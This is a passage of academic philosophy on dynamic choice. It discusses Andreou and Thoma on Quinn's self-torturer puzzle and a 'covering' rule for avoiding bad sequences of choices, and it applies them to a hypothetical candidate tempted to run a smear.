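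Chrisoula Andreou (2016), in *Figuring Out How to Proceed with Evaluation After Figuring Out What Matters*, thinks Gauthier's contrast between judging acts directly and judging them through ways of deliberating is misleading, because even the most direct evaluation of an intentional act involves evaluating ways of deliberating about what to do. She would instead ask whether to evaluate acts and deliberation as a whole or through time. This distinction fits the candidate's problem well. Evaluated as a whole, the candidate's honest plan gives her 80% and the alternative 70%, but evaluated in March, the alternative gives her 90% and the honest plan still 80%.

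### The self-torturer

Sometimes an agent needs to stick to a plan even when nobody else is reading her intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, certain preferences can lead a person to make a series of decisions that serves her ongoing concerns very badly. Warren Quinn described a famous example in 1990. A man wears a device that gives him pain. He can turn it up one setting at a time, receiving a large payment for each increase, but he can never turn it down. Each increase is so slight that he always prefers the next setting and the money. Yet he would rather be at the first setting with no money than at the last, rich and in agony.

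In *Choosing Well* (2023), Andreou argues that such preferences are rationally permissible but that the man must not let them lead him to the last setting. Thoma (2024) summarises her argument in *Preferences*. People compare options with one another and also sort them into categories such as "great", "good" and "terrible", and rationality requires an agent not to end up in a worse category than she could have. No single increase takes the man clearly from one category to the next, so the requirement has to apply to the whole series of choices. To satisfy it, he must stop somewhere, even though he would prefer to go one setting further.

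Like Gauthier's agent, he acts against his preference without needing a new one. But he can justify this better, because his preferences contradict each other across the series and he can't satisfy them all.

Thoma agrees that he should stop, but doubts that he needs the categories. She borrows a rule from Nicholas Miller's work on voting. One option *covers* another if it is preferred to that option and to everything that option is preferred to. The rule is never to end up with a covered option. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. The agent starts with A, swaps it for B, swaps B for C, and then pays a small fee to get A back. A covers the result, A minus the fee, because A is better than both A minus the fee and C, the only option that A minus the fee beats. So the agent must refuse one of the swaps, even though she would prefer to make it. Similarly, some money with mild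 pain covers great wealth with torture, so the man can rule out the highest settings using only his preferences.

Thoma, however, doesn't think an agent's choices should ultimately be judged by preferences between options. People usually form these preferences after deliberating, and can get them wrong by their own standards. The man starts from what she calls partial attitudes, such as wanting less pain and wanting more money. If he came to prefer an option that was worse in one respect and better in none, he should ignore that preference. She thinks Andreou's categories can be mistaken in the same way.

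The rule about covered options won't get our candidate the endorsement. Her preferences don't form a cycle, and by her own standards they contain no mistake. Winning the endorsement and then running a smear gives her 90%, which is better than every other option, so it covers them all. If she has the endorsement in March, the rule requires her to run the smear, and if she knows this in January, the editor will know it too.
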